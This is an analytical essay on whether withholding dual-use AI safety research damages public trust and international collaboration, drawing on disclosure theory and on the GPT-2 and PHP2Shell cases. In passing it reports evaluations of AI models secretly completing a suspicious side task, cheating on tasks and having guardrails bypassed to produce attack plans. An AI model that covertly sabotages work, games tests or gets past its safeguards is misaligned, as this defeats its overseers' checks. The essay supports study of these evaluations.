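# Does withholding dual-use AI safety research damage public trust and international AI collaboration?

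## What AI safety research is withheld, by whom and why?

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used both to protect and to harm. A method for finding weak points in software helps the people who repair the software and also the people who want to break into it. Much of AI safety research, the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious damage and how to prevent it, is dual-use. A researcher who gets a chatbot to explain an attack on a water plant has found a fault that the developer needs to know about and that a saboteur could exploit. AI companies and governments therefore keep part of this work from the public. This secrecy may prevent harm, but it may also weaken citizens' trust in the institutions that test AI, the standing of safety research among scientists, and the joint projects that governments have set up to do such research.

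### Two kinds of study

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, also lists chemical and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation and the ability to act autonomously among the things to test. Some of these evaluations are harmless to read about because their results don't give anyone a weapon. For example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could slip a suspicious side task into ordinary work without attracting attention when told to do so. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) quotes the result that the model did this significantly better than its predecessors.

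The other kind of study reports a safety failure, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intent or its safeguards do not work. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published a harmless example, a write-up of how AI models cheat on tests that ask them to carry out a task on their own. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, reported a more sensitive one in November 2026. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that GAO investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for attacks, and that the systems' guardrails failed to stop them. An agency can disclose such a failure without publishing the prompts or the plans.

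The useful part of a result is harder to separate from the hazardous part when the result is reassuring, because the details that make it believable may be the ones a misuser wants. Current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, as *The Singapore Consensus* acknowledges, so anyone who reports that a model could not help with a weapon has to show how hard the testers tried to make it help. But the same agenda warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

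### Who holds the findings

Most of the evidence originates inside the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that can see some of the developer's evidence. One of them is METR, a nonprofit that tests these models and reviews their developers' safety claims. Anthropic has started to give a METR team employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

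In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that assesses new AI systems, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026) gives CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and its budget as $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, links similar government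 bodies across several countries.

### From delay to silence

A restriction is any limit on who may read a finding. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divided decisions about releasing research into how much to release, when, and to whom. In practice, these choices combine into a few familiar forms, listed below roughly from mildest to strictest.

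| Form | What the public gets | Who can still check the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The whole study, later | Anyone after release; until then, the holder and anyone it tells early |
| Redaction | The study with some passages removed | Anyone, but only for what remains |
| Summary only | Conclusions without the detailed evidence | Nobody outside, beyond judging whether the conclusions sound plausible |
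| Selected readers | At most, those readers' verdict | The selected readers, as far as their access goes |
| Classification | Nothing, or a short official statement | Officials and contractors with security clearance |
| Silence | Nothing, not even that the study exists | The people who did the work |

The order of these restrictions by severity is open to dispute. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) puts delay at the restrictive end of a four-step ladder, after redaction and controlled access. This delay would last until the risk has fallen or defences exist, which could take a long time. Computer security uses a shorter delay, called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a weakness tells those who can fix it before telling the public. Outsiders lose little from a delay with a fixed end date, but a delay without one could become permanent.

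Redactions also vary widely in how much they remove. When METR read the full version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it found that the five removed passages did not greatly affect its conclusions. Eight months later, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Readers know this because METR had kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes another METR report that omitted some supporting context without marking each gap.

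Summaries raise a different problem, because someone has to choose what goes into them. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near-miss that exposed an important weakness, which a developer might press to leave out by arguing that it caused no harm. They also describe an exit clause, a contract term that lets the developer block all the findings, so that the public learns only the purpose and dates of the review. Readers might then assume that the result was good just because a review took place.

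Sharing withheld research with selected readers allows some outside checking and can change what the public knows. Anthropic told METR privately that its side-task experiments had methodological problems and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than the reported figure, and METR published that admission. METR also read a private version of a later report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Private sharing can therefore benefit the public too, provided that the selected readers may publish their disagreements.

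Such readers receive different levels of detail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a range from yes-or-no statements about a company's internal tests, through details of method, to full transcripts. Transcripts let an evaluator catch a misleading result, but they may also contain hazardous information. Governments also receive information selectively, often on the developer's terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that aims to tell the authorities about a model posing a serious unmitigated risk, but keeps discretion over what it tells them and does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports. Classification differs from these arrangements because the state sets the limits on disclosure and can punish breaches.

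Withholding is hardest to study when nobody discloses that the research exists, because outsiders do not know what to ask for. One case that did become public dates from October 2024, when about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise run by the US standards agency NIST and the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, and the agency never released the results. A participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the group had written its report.

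When disappointing or awkward results go unpublished, the published ones give a false picture of the whole. Researchers in other fields call this the file drawer problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks evaluators what legal or strategic constraints limited publication and how they deal with the risk of unreported tests. Navaie would have the holder of a restricted finding publish a log entry with the kind of material withheld, the names of those who decided to withhold it, and a date for reviewing the decision. The entry would reveal very little about the finding, but it would let others know about the restriction and contest it.

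### A study is not a model

People often discuss withholding research together with withholding AI systems. In February 2019, OpenAI published an account of its work on GPT-2, a program that writes text, but announced that it would not immediately release the full version because of concerns about malicious use. Whittlestone and Ovadya recount that some researchers supported the decision, while others called it futile or a way to create hype.

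The reverse case now matters more, where a company sells a model to the public but withholds some of what it knows about the model's dangers. This only partly keeps outsiders uninformed, because they can test the model themselves and see what happens when it is used. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. No such evidence exists for a model that a company uses only internally, so if the company withholds its study of that model, outsiders have almost no information about the model's dangers.

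Distinguishing the study from the model also allows a middle position. Navaie compares AI developers to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise the drug. On this view, evidence transparency means publishing the evidence behind a conclusion about risk so that readers can judge it for themselves, but does not require publishing a working attack or the model's internals. The comparison is helpful, but it fails where the evidence is itself the attack, as with a list of prompts that defeat a safeguard.

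### Three motives that look alike

Institutions withhold safety findings to prevent misuse, protect trade secrets, or avoid embarrassment and political trouble. They openly acknowledge the first two reasons. Anthropic, for example, writes that it cannot share everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive.

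Nobody announces the third motive, so the evidence for it is thin. The Decoder wrote that the NIST study was withheld, "reportedly" for political reasons. The participant who blogged about the study noted only that it was January 2025, when the US presidency changed hands, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. Charnock and colleagues expect that developers may worry about evaluators uncovering improprieties that carry reputational or legal risks. This is a reasonable guess about incentives, but they don't document a case.

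Outsiders cannot easily tell why text was deleted from a paper, because the best evidence is the deleted text itself. The stated reason may not be the real one, and preventing misuse is the most respectable reason to give. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that laboratories could use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Navaie worries that an exception for hazardous information could become a cover for "selective opacity".

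METR's review of March 2026 is the closest thing to a test of such labels. Anthropic had labelled four of its five redactions as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR read the full text and found the labels broadly fair, but corrected two of them. One "intellectual property" passage contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and the "public safety" passage also concerned the company's operational security. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, but that disclosing all five would not have much improved the public's understanding of the risk. The review is some evidence against the view that safety labels usually hide other reasons, but it covers only five passages in one report. METR did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave other privately shared material out of the report altogether.

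A single redaction can also have both commercial and safety motives. METR quoted Anthropic as saying that its redactions of November 2026 were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This appears to be a commercial reason, but someone who fears a race towards more powerful AI could also call it a safety reason, and the redacted document would not show whether safety was a motive. Contracts can at least forbid developers from removing findings merely because they are unfavourable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed limits of this kind, which Charnock and colleagues describe. Under his proposal, developers could still remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material. Only someone who has read the removed passage can tell whether the developer kept to the rule.

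### What would count as damage

Secrecy about safety research could do harm in front of three audiences, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

Public trust is the general public's willingness to rely on an institution's statements and decisions. Withholding research would damage it if people became less willing to do so because they learned of the restriction. The clearest evidence would come from comparing similar groups, only one of which is told that an agency withheld its report. General unease about AI is not evidence of this damage. ABC News described growing public anxiety in November 2026, when CAISI had stopped publishing, but the anxiety was about reports of out-of-control AI agents, which would worry people whether or not CAISI published. A fall in trust is also not always a loss, since people may have trusted an institution more than it deserved.

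Scientific credibility depends on how far researchers can check a finding and so have reason to believe it. A restriction damages it when competent outsiders can no longer repeat a test or trace how a conclusion follows from the evidence. The harm can extend beyond a single finding. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while having to rely on opaque judgment. However, credibility is low to begin with. Navaie reviewed ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave acceptably, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. This evidence is weak, because a single coder assessed only ten papers and the 95 per cent interval for the share citing such a check extends to about 28 per cent. Still, much safety research goes unchecked for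 reasons unrelated to secrecy, and a fair estimate of the damage from withholding has to exclude it.

Partner governments decide a joint project's political durability, meaning whether it keeps its members, funding and mandate when governments or circumstances change. A member leaving, paying less or narrowing the project's task would be a sign of damage if there is also evidence that withheld results contributed to the decision. The timing alone proves little, because elections and budget cuts also end collaborations. Damage can also occur without any member leaving, if members quietly stop sending each other results. The same restriction can also please one audience at the expense of another. Two governments that exchange classified test results may trust each other more, while their citizens don't learn the results and outside scientists can't check them.

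## When does withholding a finding prevent harm?

Withholding a safety finding is worth a loss of trust only if it stops someone from doing damage. It plausibly does in some cases, but in others the attackers already know about the finding, or the people at risk could have protected themselves if someone had told them.

### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that causes harm or helps somebody cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard, because a skilled person could work from it directly. An idea hazard can arise from a general idea without such detail. For example, once people knew that splitting atoms could power a bomb, a well-equipped team could work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even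 when the information is already public, because a person who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and gains a lot from learning which ones experts fear most.

Redacting a report can remove one hazard and leave another. Suppose testers report that an AI model gave useful help with one kind of attack but not with nine others. Deleting the transcripts removes the data hazard, but a would-be attacker can still learn from the report which of the ten to try. There can therefore be a case for withholding conclusions as well as methods.

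Publication can also make experts less candid. Bostrom cites evidence from one study that members of the committee that sets US interest rates voiced less dissent once the committee began publishing detailed transcripts. Staff who review a dangerous AI model might write more guardedly if they expected the public to read every draft.

Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these hazards are. He thought the best response is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. Secrecy can also backfire, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He added that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

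### The least cautious holder decides

Several groups often hold the same dangerous finding, and any of them can release it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed that if each group acts on its own judgement, such findings will be released more often than is best for everyone, even when all the groups want the common good. The group that most underestimates the harm is the most likely to publish. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

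The risk that someone publishes a harmful finding grows quickly with the number of people who hold it. Suppose, for example, that publishing a certain finding would be a mistake, and that each holder independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. With ten holders, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40 per cent. With twenty holders, it is about 64 per cent. The risk rises even though each holder is as careful as before, because one mistaken publication is enough and nobody can take it back.

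*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes a norm against acting alone in such situations. Someone who has a finding and favours releasing it would defer to the others who have it, or to a shared procedure such as review before publication.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* disputes that the curse applies to all agents. A holder who knows that nine equally informed colleagues have stayed quiet can treat their silence as evidence against publishing and hold back too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people invoke the curse to stop others from acting, when acting without permission is mostly beneficial. The arithmetic also assumes that holders make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they trained in the same field and read the same evidence. The curse is reversed when every member of a group can veto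 publication, because the most cautious member then decides for all and the group publishes too little.

### What attackers gain and what defenders gain

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes judging a finding by comparing how much its publication would help people who want to misuse it with how much it would help people trying to prevent the misuse.

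Withholding a finding prevents little harm if attackers would discover it themselves or learn it from each other, so the first step is to ask whether they would. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the common argument that a rival group will soon publish the same result, since every group could use it to excuse publishing. They would have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

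A published finding helps attackers only if they notice it, understand it, and have the money, equipment and other skills that the publication does not supply. Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on the form of publication. A scientific insight mainly helps experts who could not quite have reached it alone, while ready-made code helps people with less skill.

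Defenders may also know of the danger already, in which case a warning is redundant. They are more likely to know when a technology has one obvious misuse than when it has many hidden weaknesses. If the warning is news to them, its value depends on how many people start looking for a solution, whether one exists, and how quickly it spreads. A website's owner can fix a flaw for all visitors at once, but replacing faulty locks across a city takes much longer. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers, as when a detector's design shows them how to avoid it.

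Shevlane and Dafoe count only effects on security, leaving out other benefits of publishing such as scientific progress, civilian control of research and the international ties that shared science creates. Publishing a finding could therefore be better overall even when withholding it would be better for security.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a weakness would cause 100 units of damage if attackers used it while every target was unprotected. If the finder keeps it secret and does nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that attackers discover and use it. If the finder publishes it, the chance rises to 60 per cent. Expected harm is 100 units multiplied by the chance of an attack and the share of targets still unprotected.

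| What the finder does | Chance of attack | Targets still unprotected | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it secret; nobody fixes it | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Publishes; a fix spreads fast | 60% | 5% | 3 |
| Publishes; no fix exists | 60% | 100% | 60 |
| Tells only those who can fix it, and they do | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |

Publication makes an attack six times as likely in the second and third rows. Expected harm falls from 10 to 3 when a fix reaches nearly everyone before the attack, but rises from 10 to 60 when there is no fix.

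To generalise this calculation, let p be the chance of an attack if the finding stays secret and the weakness stays unfixed, q the chance if the finding is public, and f the share of targets that the fix protects. Publishing does less harm than withholding when q × (1 − f) is smaller than p. With the numbers above, the fix has to reach more than 83 per cent of targets. But if attackers had a 50 per cent chance of finding the weakness themselves, a fix that reached 17 per cent would be enough.

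The last row supports coordinated disclosure. Telling only the people who can repair the weakness causes the least harm, provided that the secret does not leak and that they do repair it. The row also shows that publishing adds nothing to security when one party can apply the whole fix. There may still be other reasons to publish, such as letting outsiders check that the repair happened.

### Why software is a poor guide to AI

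Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI researchers had been borrowing arguments from computer security, where disclosure has a good record. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives less protection. These conditions resemble the second row of the table.

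In some fields, publishing a finding can help attackers without giving defenders a fix. Some viruses have no vaccine, so instructions for making them would help an attacker but not a doctor. This worry also drove the dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011–12. Similarly, plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the system, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

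Shevlane and Dafoe argued that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are harder to repair than code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software patch can fix. Software that detects AI output helps only partly. The team behind Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, found that once a detector had filtered its output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

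Their argument mostly concerns research that makes AI more capable, and it doesn't apply to every safety finding. A researcher might find a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards. If the chatbot runs on the developer's own computers and the developer has a fix that works, the developer can apply it for all users at once, which is close to the software case. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot recall the copies, and the finding is closer to the third row of the table. A single rule for all "AI safety research" would therefore be wrong for many findings.

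### GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce convincing fake product reviews, comments and news. This was an early public test of withholding AI research to prevent harm. OpenAI released the larger trained models in stages over the following months and called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

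Critics also used the language of computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI was taking several. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said they were dangerous and argued for openness because researchers needed access to guard against misuse. The Grover team made a similar case for publishing, although it also withheld its larger models for several months and gave them only to researchers who asked.

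The students' version was evidence that the delay could not keep GPT-2 from a determined group, but it was weaker evidence about everyone else. The students were two computer scientists at a leading university, with more skill than most people who write fake reviews, and by publishing their copy they removed the barrier for people who could not have built one. Some critics had also objected that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but newer models, including Grover, soon began to remove that limitation. Shevlane and Dafoe took this as a reason to judge a line of research by what it will lead to rather than by the faults of its first model.

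OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. Without a comparison, nobody can tell which. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that people also disagreed about the purpose of such restrictions. Someone who expected much more dangerous systems soon could support the delay as practice, whatever they thought of GPT-2 itself.

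### The PHP leak of October 2026

A more recent case tested coordinated disclosure under pressure. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run programs on other people's servers. Outside reviewers using AI tools had helped to expose the flaws, which were in ordinary web software rather than an AI system.

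*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), from The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that funds much of the work on the language, describes a flaw that stayed private for a long time. A developer found the first signs of it in 2024. The security team considered several repairs, each with drawbacks, and could not agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months, partly because the team was small and knew of no practical attack. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". This case fits the first row of the table, in which a finding stays private and nobody fixes it. Disclosure might have forced a decision, but it would also have told attackers where to look.

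On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault. On 24 August another firm, Wiz, reported a further way to exploit it. When three teams report the same fault within two weeks, the chance that attackers will find it too is probably well above 10 per cent. Secrecy could allow time for a repair, but it was unlikely to last.

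Fixing the PHP flaws took about ten weeks and changed 390 files, according to Daubois (2026) in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. Meanwhile, the maintainers confidentially told the largest web hosting companies about the flaws so that the companies could protect their servers before the public announcement. The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned date. Then an anonymous forum post appeared, screenshots of it spread, and the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day.

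The unilateralist's curse explains only some of these leaks. The software supplier Chainguard shipped fixes before the agreed date, and the PHP Foundation accused it of breaking the embargo, as Gooding (2026) reported in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*. Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of attacks had justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing and thought the company had made the wrong call. This fits the curse as Bostrom and his colleagues described it, in which one holder judges the balance differently and acts for everybody. But a forum user who leaked the news did not know that any restriction existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, and so never weighed the risk. Telling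 more companies about a flaw in advance spreads the fix further, but it also makes both kinds of leak more likely.

Some attackers did not need the leak. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to exploit the flaws date from 17 October, three days before the leak. Amazon also detected some early attacks. Whittaker's view in *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) is that the early attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Mass attempts began soon after the fixes came out. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said on 22 October that none had yet worked.

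That changed within days. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a breach at a European government body in which attackers obtained login secrets. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counted 24 compromised firewalls after attacks on targets in four countries. Still, the title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* indicates that the mass break-ins many had feared did not arrive in October.

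Whittaker credits partly coordinated disclosure, because the biggest hosting companies had their fixes early, and partly luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The security commentator Sanabria noted in the second week that the public attack programs did not seem to work, while Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones and had not released them. If so, withholding the working attacks mattered more than hiding the flaws' existence. In Bostrom's terms, the leak created an idea hazard and an attention hazard, but the firms still controlled the most dangerous data.

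Keeping the flaws only partly secret also caused harm. Daubois found that the rumours were right about how serious the problem was but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated advice on protecting a server applied to only one of the two flaws, and none of the articles he read included the official advisory's first recommendation for a temporary defence. Administrators therefore had a day of alarm without reliable instructions. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins does not prove that it had, because the alarm may be why many administrators installed the fix in time.

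### A trial with 153 novices

The case for withholding looks strongest in biology, because a fix may not exist. Yet some of the most useful evidence about AI and biological risk contains little that an attacker could use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

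The researchers published a result that governments could not have learned from written tests of the models, without telling attackers anything about how to carry out a procedure. The sensitive parts of such a study are the details of the tasks, such as the protocols, the mistakes people made and the advice that helped them. The public doesn't need these details to understand the result, but a specialist needs at least some of them to judge whether the tasks resemble the work of making a weapon. Sharing them with selected readers therefore makes more sense here than publishing them in full or withholding them from everyone.

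The trial is only partly reassuring, because a study of 153 people can miss a modest effect and the models of late 2026 are much more capable than those it tested. It was also easier to publish because it did not find that the models helped novices. If they had helped a great deal, the main finding alone would have been an idea hazard, because people with bad intentions would have learned from it that the method was worth trying. But if researchers published every reassuring trial and withheld every alarming one, readers would soon learn to treat a missing result as bad news.

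## How do outsiders interpret silence about a safety result?

Economists have a theory that predicts when outsiders should take silence about a result as a bad sign. They developed it for salesmen and company managers, who know more about their products than customers and investors do, but it can be applied to AI developers with some changes.

### Why silence looks like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty.

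In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any piece of data about a product but cannot misreport it. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming anything he conceals is very unfavourable, so he does best by revealing everything.

The argument also works for AI safety. Suppose a test of a model's safeguards is equally likely to have a strong, middling or weak result. Outsiders who know the result rate the model at 90, 60 or 30 points, respectively, and every developer wants the highest rating it can get.

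1. If no developer published, outsiders would rate every model at the average, 60. A developer with a strong result can raise its rating to 90 by publishing, so it publishes.
2. Outsiders now know that a silent developer does not have a strong result. They rate its model at 45, the average of 60 and 30. A developer with a middling result gains 15 points by publishing, so it publishes too.
3. Only developers with weak results are still silent, and outsiders rate their models at 30. Silence no longer gains them anything.

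Economists call this process unravelling. It continues only while someone in the silent group would gain by speaking. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) notes that in the early models someone always would, and shows that in a broader class of situations, disclosure can be partial or absent.

Outsiders can reliably take silence as a sign of a bad result only if they know the developer has a result, they can check what it publishes, and publishing has no drawbacks. Dual-use research often fails the last condition because publishing it may help an attacker.

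Silence is also easier to interpret when everyone agrees on what counts as good news. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) argues that silence can be the safest choice for someone who is unsure what the audience wants. AI developers have a mixed audience, since a finding that a model can break into computers may alarm the public and impress customers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

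### When there may be nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has any information. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes how sellers with bad news can then "pool" with sellers who have no news.

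In the example above, suppose that half of all developers never ran the test. Outsiders rate their models at 60, the average for an untested model. If developers with weak results also stay silent, they make up a quarter of the silent group, and the group's average rating is 52.5. A developer with a weak result stays silent because it gets 52.5 points that way and only 30 by publishing. A developer with a middling result still publishes because it gets 60.

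As testing becomes more common, silence is less likely to mean that a developer has not run the test. If only one developer in ten has not run it, three-quarters of the silent group are hiding weak results, and the group's rating falls to 37.5. A law requiring every developer to run a test could therefore make silence more suspicious, even if it did not require anyone to publish the results.

Developers also choose which tests to run. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) describes a version of Dye's model in which the sender picks a test and can then pretend it produced no result. A developer could exploit this by choosing a test that often gives no clear answer.

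Outsiders can later discover that a silent developer was withholding a result. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. Managers may then release information showing that things are not as bad as investors feared, which reveals that they had been withholding it. Similarly, if a developer responds to a leak within hours by publishing a detailed, reassuring study, outsiders can infer that it already had the study.

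### Security as a reason and as a cover

When security is a plausible reason for withholding a result, outsiders cannot treat every silence as an admission of a bad result, because some developers would withhold a hazardous result whether it was good or bad for them. The possibility that no result exists has a similar effect. The security reason protects honest developers, but a developer that wants to hide an embarrassing result can also give it.

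How suspicious outsiders should be depends on how often developers withhold each kind of result. Suppose that 30 per cent of safety results are bad, and that developers withhold 80 per cent of the bad results and 20 per cent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 results, 300 are bad and developers withhold 240 of them. The other 700 are good, and developers withhold 140. The chance that a withheld result is bad is therefore

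240 / (240 + 140) ≈ 0.63.

Silence has raised the probability of a bad result from 30 per cent to about 63 per cent. It has also made the published results look better than the full set of results, since only about 10 per cent of the published ones are bad.

Now suppose a trusted reviewer decides what to withhold based only on whether publication would be hazardous. If hazard is unrelated to whether a result is good or bad, the reviewer might withhold 40 per cent of each kind, which is 120 bad results and 280 good ones. The probability that a withheld result is bad then stays at 0.30.

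| Who decides, and how | Bad results withheld | Good results withheld | Chance that a withheld result is bad | Chance that a published result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, who tend to hide bad results | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| A reviewer, when hazard is unrelated to the result | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| A reviewer, when bad results are more often hazardous | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |

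The reviewer in the second row withholds 400 results, slightly more than the 380 the developers withhold in the first. Suspicion depends on the difference between the two withholding rates, so an institution can withhold many results without giving outsiders a reason to think worse of what it hides.

These calculations assume that every result is either good or bad, and that outsiders know a result exists, know the withholding rates, share the same initial estimate of 30 per cent and have no other clues. In practice, outsiders would have to guess the rates, and two people with different opinions of a developer could reasonably interpret the same silence differently.

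Hazard is probably also related to the result. A test showing that a model can help someone make a weapon is bad news, and its details are probably more dangerous than those of a test in which the model failed to help. In the third row, which allows for this, an entirely honest reviewer withholds more of the bad results, so silence is again a bad sign. The reviewer could remove this effect by announcing whether each result was good or bad and withholding only the details, but in some cases that announcement alone would help an attacker.

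Even at the rates in the first row, most silent developers could be honest. For example, 60 per cent of developers might hide every bad result and publish every good one, while the other 40 per cent, who are honest, withhold half of their good results and half of their bad ones on security grounds. Together they would withhold 80 per cent of bad results and 20 per cent of good ones, and slightly more than half of the withheld results would come from the honest group. Outsiders could not tell the two groups apart, so they would put the chance that any withheld result is bad at 63 per cent, when the true figure is 30 per cent for the honest group and 100 per cent for the others.

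### How people respond in an experiment

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to the other player, the receiver, or leaves the report blank. The sender cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more the closer the guess is, while the sender earns more the higher the guess is.

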